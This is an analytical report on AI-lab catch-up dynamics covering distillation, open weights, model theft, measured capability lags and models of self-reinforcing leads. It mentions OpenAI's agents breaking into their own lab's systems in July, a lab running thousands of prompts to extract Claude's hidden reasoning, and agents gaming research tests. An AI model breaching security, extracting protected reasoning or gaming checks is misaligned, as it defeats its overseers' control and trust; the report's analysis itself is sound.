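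The most useful evidence comes from followers whose access got worse. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The claim comes from one anonymous person, but someone close to Z.ai has little reason to exaggerate its dependence on American models. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, so distillation clearly hasn't removed its need for chips.

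### How leaders try to stop distillation

Leaders hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most valuable thing to train on. A single prompt from a distiller may look harmless, so they look for patterns in the traffic, such as tens of thousands of close variants from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also shares what it finds with other labs and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them less useful to customers.

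Labs that distill other developers' models adapt when they are blocked. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another pool. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests looking for ways to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Labs also buy saved conversations from resellers, which banning the labs' own accounts won't prevent. Lambert thought it almost impossible to block distillation completely, and that still seems right, although Z.ai's delay suggests that partial blocking already hurts followers.

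Leaders use distillation too. Lambert believes one version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, got much of its strength from internal distillation of Opus. But a follower gains a teacher it could not have afforded to build, and the leader's chips generate the teacher's answers. Distillation does more to close the gap than any other legal or nearly legal route.

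### Open-weight models and open research agents

A follower that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it on its own records, keep it for good and run it without a seller's usage limits or account bans. The follower usually does not get the training data, the full training code or the record of what failed, so it can use the model much more easily than it can build the next one.

Free weights are still expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 5.6 terabytes, enough to require 70 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, those chips cost about $2,500 to $5,000 a day. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce the number of chips to 18 but lower the model's quality somewhat. One set of chips can serve many agents at once, so running its own chips is good value for a laboratory with plenty of work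 for them, but a laboratory with one or two agents would do better to pay a hosting company.

Followers can also learn part of the method from open research agents. In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits a training script, runs it and keeps the changes that work. Anyone can use the program to learn how to set up this loop, and an open-weight model can serve as the agent. Followers must supply their own problem worth working on and tests that the agent cannot game. They also need software for training on thousands of chips, which they cannot learn to write from autoresearch's single-chip script.

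Leading developers have mostly kept this route closed by not publishing their models' weights. Open models come largely from Chinese companies, which are followers themselves, and from companies whose policies keep changing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay in 2024 calling open AI "the path forward", but by April 2026 Meta was backing away from it. Baidu moved toward openness after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. A developer that stops publishing models cannot recall the ones it has already released. Fist and colleagues argue that if a Chinese developer published the weights of a model as capable as Claude Mythos, anyone able to pay for the compute would permanently have its hacking skills.

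Open weights help followers more than leaders, because a leader has little use for a model weaker than its own, though it can learn from the accompanying papers. The followers furthest behind gain the most, since a company close to the frontier already has a model about as good. Open models trail the best closed ones, so downloading them cannot by itself put anyone in the lead.

### Renting the leader's model

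A follower that pays for access can use the leader's model to do its own AI research. In METR's pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 needed about half as many hours to speed up a training script as people with an older model. The follower does not get the model's weights, the leader's internal tools or its unreleased models, and it must supply its own judgement and compute for experiments.

Alibaba is the clearest case so far of a follower using a leader's model for AI research. According to Anthropic, besides collecting training data, Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal model-development infrastructure and reinforcement-learning environments, and to advance its model architecture research.

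Parker Whitfill, who worked with Wu on the elasticity estimates, has used this route to question the common belief that recursive self-improvement would lock in the leader's advantage. He argues that it could instead favor the second mover. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival then takes GPT-8 and uses it to train GPT-9. The rival is now ahead and has spent far less, because OpenAI paid for GPT-7 and GPT-8.

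Buying access to a leader's model is more likely to make catching up cheaper than to let a follower take the lead. Most R&D spending goes on finding out what works, and a follower using GPT-8 would get the benefit of two generations of that spending for the price of a subscription. But OpenAI would have GPT-8 before anyone else could buy it and would already be using it to develop GPT-9, so a rival would have to finish the last step faster despite starting later. GPT-8 would also probably be unable to provide the recipe used to train it, and the recipe might not be enough. Fable 5 fell short of a recent human training method even after Epoch gave it the paper.

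Compute is the larger obstacle. Under the formula in which research effort depends on labour and experiment compute with equal weights, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, which can therefore run only a tenth as many agents, does a tenth of the research. Renting as many of the leader's agents as the leader uses would raise the follower's research effort to 18 percent of the leader's if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, to 32 percent if it is 1 and to 43 percent if it is 2. The tenfold gap would shrink to between two and six times. That is a big gain, mainly for the follower, but few followers could afford as many agents as a frontier developer runs, and the leader would earn money on every agent it rented out.

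### Keeping the best models inside

The usual reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI would not sell GPT-8. It could use its best agents internally and sell weaker ones, sell capable agents that do only narrow jobs, or sell finished products made with AI. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which it might want to do anyway if AI researchers need a lot of chips.

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered models the company had not released, and Anthropic already gives only selected organizations access to Mythos 5. Restricting access seems to work against distillation, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. Fist and colleagues warn that more automation inside a leading company could widen the gap between its internal models and the public ones.

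A less strict barrier would be to sell the model but forbid customers to use it to build a competitor. Terms of service have long included such clauses, but developers have rarely enforced them. Enforcement would be hard because an agent does the same work when it fixes a data pipeline for a rival AI company as when it fixes one for a bank, and because rivals can use false accounts, as Alibaba did to gain access. Governments can add their own controls, but they would also have difficulty telling customers apart.

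Holding models back is also expensive. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only slightly more than it spent on R&D compute, and a company that stopped selling its best model would have to find that money elsewhere. Lambert expects no leading lab to risk giving up paid access through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. Competition among the leaders makes withholding models harder still. If Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI sells one almost as good, followers will buy OpenAI's, so their access depends on the most willing seller. Internal-only use therefore seems more likely to delay followers than to stop them. The delay sets followers back further as progress speeds up, because a leader that improves twice as fast gets twice as far ahead during a three-month delay.

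### Theft of weights and code

Followers could steal a model such as GPT-8 even if OpenAI declined to sell it. Stolen weights would give them the whole model, without usage limits, monitoring or fees. Stolen code would give them the tools and settings for training the next model. The best-known case of code theft involves a former Google software engineer, whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

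A thief has to run stolen weights on its own chips, which is a serious limit for a follower short of compute. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many agents and experiments. In the simple formula it does a tenth of the research, less than it would do with rented agents running on the leader's hardware. Stolen weights improve the quality of a follower's agents without increasing their number. They also go out of date within months, so the thief has to steal again or learn to build the next model. A government could partly solve the chip shortage by gathering several companies' chips in one place.

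Theft favours followers more than any other route, because the leader gets nothing in return. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said Chinese methods were increasingly aggressive and ranged from distillation to traditional espionage. He warned that the most extreme would have substantial support from China's security services. Few companies could defend themselves alone against an adversary with that support. Models kept internal can also be stolen, and they become more attractive targets as the leader gains more from them.

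Fist and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. This implies that the industry has no agreed standard yet. They also want intelligence agencies to do more to counter threats to American AI companies.

Better security would slow the leaders down, as it did OpenAI after the July break-in by its own agents. Each permission that makes agents useful, such as starting jobs without asking, also creates a way for weights or code to get out. A leader with a long head start can restrict those permissions and stay ahead. One only a few weeks ahead of its nearest American rival has much less reason to restrict them, even though weak security might let a foreign follower catch up with both.

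## How long followers have taken to catch up so far

Followers have taken between about three months and two years to match a leading AI system. Most measurements concern finished models, because labs release those on known dates and outsiders can test them. The calendar lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and follower's scores on a given day, and it widens when progress speeds up even if the lag stays the same.

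### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Researchers elsewhere waited about two years to get the weights of a comparable model, Meta's OPT-175B. Some attempts in between fell short, including Huawei's PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI. An average catch-up time leaves out attempts like these because they never caught up.

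RoseTTAFold's seven months were likewise only the time it took to nearly match AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models followed o1 even faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores, and *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) counts this as a lag of 4.3 months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

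Scores are only part of catching up, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from summer 2026 that can do many of the coding jobs customers pay Anthropic for.

These cases are weak evidence that delays have shrunk from two years to four months. GPT-3 required a training run of a size that few organizations had attempted, while R1 added a new stage of training to a base model that DeepSeek already had.

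### How to count the months

A follower's score rarely matches an earlier leading model's exactly, so measuring the lag requires a rule for when the follower has caught up. Epoch AI set one for open-weight models using its Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it outscored the earlier model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

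On that generous test, open-weight models were four months behind on average. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the strict test, but a two-point gap may be too small to count on the generous test, which would make the lag shorter.

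The capability gap gives a rough check on the two answers. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six months is probably the better figure for that period.

All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long followers will need to reach today's best model won't be known until they reach it.

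### Lags measured in 2026

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. Over nearly the same period, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were only three months behind the frontier, even though many of them are Chinese. Much of the difference comes from the period before July 2024, when Meta's Llama and other non-Chinese models were ahead of Chinese open models, according to data from Ihle and colleagues. Counting only Chinese open models makes the gap notably larger in that period, but makes almost no difference from July 2024 onward.

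The measured lag depends even more on the benchmark than on the follower. Ihle and colleagues used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percent, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. In spring 2026, the lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

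The obvious explanation is that open-model developers train on public benchmark questions, or on very similar material, and choose the versions that score best. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

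But several things could inflate the lag on private benchmarks. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. The first model to cross a threshold has usually had some luck, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers run more of them. The true lag in spring 2026 was therefore probably between the public and private figures, around six to eight months.

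**Hacking ability** has been tested most carefully. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

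AISI trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them. They may still be the better guide for research agents, since research also requires following a plan for hours. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps since its testing began, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its result does not predict how long open models will take to match that jump. By October, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that it was six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

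### One model, five answers

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). The most detailed examination of that claim is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and almost none tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

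The blogger then calculated K3's lag in several ways:

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index, against the closest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Index, from trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, against the closest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, from trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forecast time for Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level | 8.6 to 11 months |

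The Artificial Analysis Index averages benchmarks using weights its makers chose, with 58 percent on agent tasks and short coding problems. ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is and finds the single ability score that best predicts a model's results on all of them. ECI is therefore the better measure of general ability, while the Artificial Analysis Index is closer to everyday usefulness. The ECI rows are uncertain because K3's score was preliminary. The last row is even less certain because the blogger had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

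Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this a first for a model about to have open weights. These scores are weak evidence that Moonshot had almost caught up, because K3 was only six weeks behind on the same index when it was about five months behind on ECI.

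In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models lagged the closed frontier. On December 3, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, so chips alone do not explain how closely a developer follows, although Amazon may have wanted a cheap model more than a strong one.

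### Whether the lag is shrinking

Researchers have found the lag both growing and shrinking. Ihle and colleagues find that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

AISI, however, found a shorter lag in hacking than a year earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models had narrowed the ECI gap to five points by September 1. Mozilla also fitted trends to METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. In that fit, the closed models' horizon is 1.74 times as long but doubles every 5.5 months, while the open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open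 models would catch up in about 11 months.

The K3 analysis shows how unreliable projections of when Chinese labs will catch up are. On the Artificial Analysis Index, the trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On ECI, the lines never cross, and Anthropic's score is rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai, the fastest of the Chinese labs. A few releases on each side can change any of these trends. Most of the evidence since 2023 fits a lag that has fluctuated around half a year.

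### When labs reported automated research

For automated research itself, there are only dated announcements and releases, most of them from the leaders.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they released or reported |
|---|---|---|
| March | Andrej Karpathy | Released autoresearch, which runs experiments on one chip |
| March | Xiaomi | Forecast that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year |
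| June | Anthropic | Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May |
| July | OpenAI | Coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months |
| September | Anthropic | Claude led about 26 percent of its AI R&D work |
| September | OpenAI | It had built an automated "research intern" |

The Xiaomi forecast came from Luo Fuli, the lead developer of the company's MiMo model. Luo told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that an "implementable and actionable path" to self-evolving models was already visible (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Announcement dates are a poor measure of progress, since they would put Xiaomi three months ahead of Anthropic, which is implausible.

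The entries describe different kinds of things. Luo made a prediction, Karpathy published a tool, and OpenAI declared that it had met a goal it had set for itself. Anthropic counted code in June and whole research tasks in September, and code is much easier to automate. Companies also have reasons to sound advanced, including when they speak at a forum full of investors. According to Chow, critics described Anthropic's June warnings about self-improving AI as marketing hype.

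Announcements can also come long after the change they describe. Claude's share of Anthropic's code began climbing in early 2025, and the 26 percent figure for September was based on work records from July. A lab that wanted to protect its lead could automate half its research without announcing it.

Measuring the lag in research methods would require the date when each lab's AI systems first led the same share of the same kinds of work. Epoch's AL0 to AL5 scale would be a reasonable basis, and Anthropic already uses it to grade its own work. If Z.ai or OpenAI published a share counted the way Anthropic counts it, one could say for the first time how many months separate that lab from Anthropic.

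### Why a lag in models may differ from a lag in research

Public lags are counted from the day a model goes on sale, but the developer's own researchers have it earlier. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 but restricted it to selected organizations, and the public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on June 9. Anthropic's researchers had a model of this class about three and a half months before ordinary customers did, though the February version may have differed from the one announced in April. scaling01 also suggests that American labs do more thorough safety testing before release, which could add another month to the real lag.

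High scores can also hide weaknesses that matter in research. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's distilled "mini" models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling a lot of knowledge. An agent with that weakness might write training code well but miss that someone had already tried its idea.

Even a short lag in models can mean a large difference in how much research a lab can hand over to AI. A follower whose best model was five months behind in July had agents roughly as good as Anthropic's in February, when Claude led almost none of the company's R&D work. By July, Claude led about a quarter of it. Some of that increase came from staff learning to delegate, so a follower that had already reorganized its work might have got more out of equally good models than Anthropic did in February.

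Followers can also adopt a leader's research methods sooner than they can match its models, because they can rent or misuse the leader's agents. Alibaba allegedly did this with Claude in the same months that Anthropic was expanding Claude's role in its own research. Anthropic's account does not include how much of Alibaba's research Claude did, so it is unclear whether Alibaba used agents in one team or in all of them.

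## When automation widens a lead and when it does not

Followers have stayed roughly half a year behind the leaders since 2023. How much weaker that leaves their models depends on the pace of progress. If effective capability (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows G-fold a year, then

capability gap = G^(calendar lag in years)

If effective capability grows fourfold a year, a follower six months behind has half the leader's capability, since 4^0.5 is 2. If it grows 16-fold a year, the same lag leaves the follower with a quarter of the leader's capability, and the follower would have to cut its lag to three months to stay at half.

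| Growth in a year | Gap at a six-month lag | Lag that keeps the gap at twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 6 months |
| 16-fold | 4-fold | 3 months |
| 256-fold | 16-fold | 1.5 months |

Growing 16-fold instead of fourfold over the same period means growing at twice the pace, because 16 is 4 × 4. METR estimated a speedup of about that size at Anthropic.

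### How late the follower automates

The leader usually automates first, and the follower's delay then determines how far apart they end up. Suppose both are growing fourfold a year and the leader is six months ahead, which is a twofold lead. If automating its research raises the leader's growth to 16-fold a year, its lead grows fourfold a year until the follower also automates.

| Follower automates after | Gap from then on | Lag from then on |
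|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2-fold | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2.8-fold | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 9 months |
| 24 months | 32-fold | 15 months |

If a follower's models are six months behind the leader's and it adopts the methods six months later, it stays six months behind, but the gap between their models doubles. A follower that adopts the methods sooner shortens its lag, and some probably will do so by renting the leader's agents. But a follower short of compute may never reach 16-fold growth, in which case the gap keeps widening after both have automated.

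The example probably exaggerates the leader's gain, because only part of a developer's progress comes from its own research. The rest comes from rivals, universities and open-source projects, which don't speed up when the developer automates its own laboratory. Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year. Suppose, as in Cotra's calculation, that one comes from more compute and the other from better methods. If the developer finds all its better methods itself and automation triples its research speed, it gets three doublings from methods and one from compute, for 16-fold growth. If it finds only 30 percent of them itself, it gets 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 = 1.6 doublings from methods. Total growth is then about sixfold a year, and each year of the follower's delay multiplies the gap by 1.5 instead of 4.

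Nobody has published a good measure of the leader's share of advances. Frontier developers may well make most of the advances that matter at the frontier, which would put the leader's share above 30 percent. The share also rises once the leader automates, in this example from 30 to 56 percent, so outside research holds the leader back less as time goes on. If close rivals automate at about the same time, outside ideas also arrive faster, but they become available to everyone.

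### A one-line model of the gap

So far the gap has only opened or stayed put. Followers also close it, by copying, distilling and hiring. The simplest model with both forces is

rate of change of the gap = φ + λ × gap

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower, so 0 is parity, 0.7 is a twofold lead and 2.3 is a tenfold lead. The first number, φ, is any advantage the leader has regardless of the gap, such as more chips. The second, λ, covers everything that depends on the size of the gap. Spillovers make λ more negative, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Self-improvement raises λ, since a leader with better models has better researchers.

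When λ is below zero, the gap settles at φ/(−λ), where the two terms cancel. When λ is above zero, it grows without limit. With φ at 0.5 and both sides starting level, the ratio develops like this:

| λ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.5, or 1.6-fold |
| −0.2 | 1.6-fold | 4.9-fold | 8.7-fold | 2.5, or 12-fold |
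| +0.2 | 1.7-fold | 73-fold | 8.6 million-fold | No limit |

The lead in the last row is absurdly large by year ten, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth before then. The first column matters more for anyone watching the race now, and it shows that the three leads are almost the same size after a year.

λ also determines what happens when the leader's special advantage ends and φ drops to zero. At −1 the remaining gap halves every eight months, and at −0.2 it halves every three and a half years. At +0.2 even a small leftover gap doubles every three and a half years.

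When λ is positive, the capability gap between developers grows, but the leader's lead in time may not. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach the highway. Similarly, if two developers each improve faster the better they already are, the capability gap grows at rate λ while the time lag stays the same. A follower can therefore stay six months behind year after year while its models fall further short of the leader's.

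### Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

For λ to be positive, the leader's research has to feed back on itself strongly enough to outweigh both spillovers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for overcoming the growing difficulty. They multiply how strongly research effort improves methods, how strongly better methods raise a model's capability, and how strongly a more capable model adds to research effort. If the product is above one, progress accelerates even when staff and compute stay fixed.

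Whitfill and Cunningham roughly estimate that the loop reaches the threshold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the loop is at about three-fifths of the threshold, and it has been getting stronger. The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of their own speedups, which are weak evidence. Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of capability on how fast methods improve the most uncertain link, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

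A leader can pull ahead temporarily without permanently crossing the threshold. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, so the leader gains at most a factor of two, and a follower can make the same gain later. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect them because AI should help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. They also warn that capability could grow narrowly. A leader might get much better at optimising its own training code but gain little in the tasks its customers pay for.

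Time also limits the loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once around the loop and help make the next one. Many economic models predict that capability will become infinite by a fixed date if returns are high enough. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks such shrinking is very unlikely, because each kind of improvement needs some minimum time. For example, training a new model takes months, and designing new chip-making equipment can take decades.

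A lead can also be measured in generations, by dividing the follower's lag by the generation time, which is how long one loop takes. If a loop takes six months and the follower is six months behind, the leader is one generation ahead. If automation cuts the loop to one month and the lag stays at six months, the leader is six generations ahead. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times, which would let outsiders see such a change.

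Ord also sketches a sequence he finds plausible, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, settles at a faster steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off near some ceiling. Even if a follower stayed six months behind throughout, the gap would change at each stage. If growth rose from fourfold to 16-fold a year, the gap would widen from twofold to fourfold, stay there while growth was steady, and close as the leader reached the ceiling. The worry is how much would happen while the gap was wide.

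### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) adds money, chips and customers, which the one-line model leaves out. Sytsma is an economist at RAND, an American research organization. Sytsma's model follows two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, for 20 years. It assumes that AI can fully substitute for human labour, so a bloc can produce more just by running more AI. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when the gap is self-reinforcing and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

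Three gaps change together, each measured as a logarithm: technology (x), deployment (z, how widely the economy uses AI) and hardware (h).

- rate of change of x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)
- rate of change of z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)
- rate of change of h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The income gap, y, grows with x and z, and with the gap in ordinary capital. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and wider use produces experience that improves the technology (β). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware slows deployment (τ). Sytsma drew the parameters at random from these ranges:

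| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Initial advantage in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Feedback of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
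| μ | Income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Output of an AI worker relative to a person | 1 to 16 times |

The links between the gaps can make a lead grow even if λx is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if β × ρ is larger than λx × λz. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, technology and deployment leads both fade at 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because β × ρ is 0.81 and λx × λz is only 0.04. In another case, where AI progress hits a wall, β × ρ is 0.005 and λx × λz is 0.0625, so the two blocs return to parity.

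Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of two settings. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading, and investment responded to productivity either quickly or slowly. The table covers the 3-month and 24-month advantages.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, income under 100-fold by year 20 | Income at least 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
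| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the gap closed, which happened in 20 to 24 percent of runs in all eight combinations. When the gap grew, a longer head start made it larger. The gaps in the middle column are smaller than they look, because the leader's income in those runs averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

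The simulation mostly shows how much the outcome depends on the sign of one parameter, λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight started with a positive value, which makes the technology gap self-reinforcing. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. That is more than three-quarters of the runs with a positive λx, compared with only about one in 18 of the rest. Because the range Sytsma chose largely determines how often λx is positive, these results do not establish an 80 percent chance that a lead becomes permanent.

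The top of that range also rests on a guess about spillovers. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying the added progress by these two fractions gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If rivals copied nearly everything, the figure would be close to zero. The calculation also seems to give the speed at which the gap widens, whereas λ has to be multiplied by the gap x to give that speed. The two are equal only when x is exactly 1, a lead of about 2.7-fold. A constant effect like this fits more naturally in φ, where a negative λ can limit the gap it creates.

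Sytsma then asked whether a follower could stop a lead that was already growing. In each run that had reached a hundredfold gap, the follower acted as soon as the leader's income was five times its own. Its two possible strategies were denial, which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion, and containment, which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each one prevented the hundredfold gap by year 20.

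| Strategy | Technology gap | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Self-reinforcing | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial | Not self-reinforcing | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment | Self-reinforcing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | Not self-reinforcing | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most in the hardest cases. When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early, and the success rate fell quickly as the lead grew. These runs also left less time to act, because they reached the hundredfold level in about ten years on average, sooner than the other runs.

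Denial fails largely because the intervention is small. Medium denial, for example, lowers λx by 0.04. Weak, medium and strong denial turn λx negative in only about 4, 8 and 12 percent of the draws where it was positive. Their success rates are similar, at 3, 6 and 12 percent, so denial probably worked mainly where it changed the sign of λx. A policy that sharply increased spillovers would do better in this model. Sytsma's denial strategy also targets the leader, whereas the leading country applies today's chip controls to a follower. A follower would find it much harder to cut off the leader's supply.

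Other assumptions matter less for the basic result. When Sytsma lets AI substitute only partly for people, lasting dominance remains possible, though its timing changes. If followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would grow very large but not without limit. The model also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want.

### When shared progress speeds up the whole field

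With more than two developers, spillovers can do more than close gaps. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment into the next model, and σ is how fast progress gets harder. When R is above one, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below one they fade. In the basic version of the model, more compute or staff makes progress faster without changing R, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying. Progress may also look quite ordinary when R has only just passed one.

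Burtsev then connects several developers, each with its own loop and some gain from every rival's improvements. The field as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no single developer is. Suppose three equal labs each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, so each lab's improvements would fade if it were alone. If each also gains 0.25 from each of the other two, the field's R is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1.

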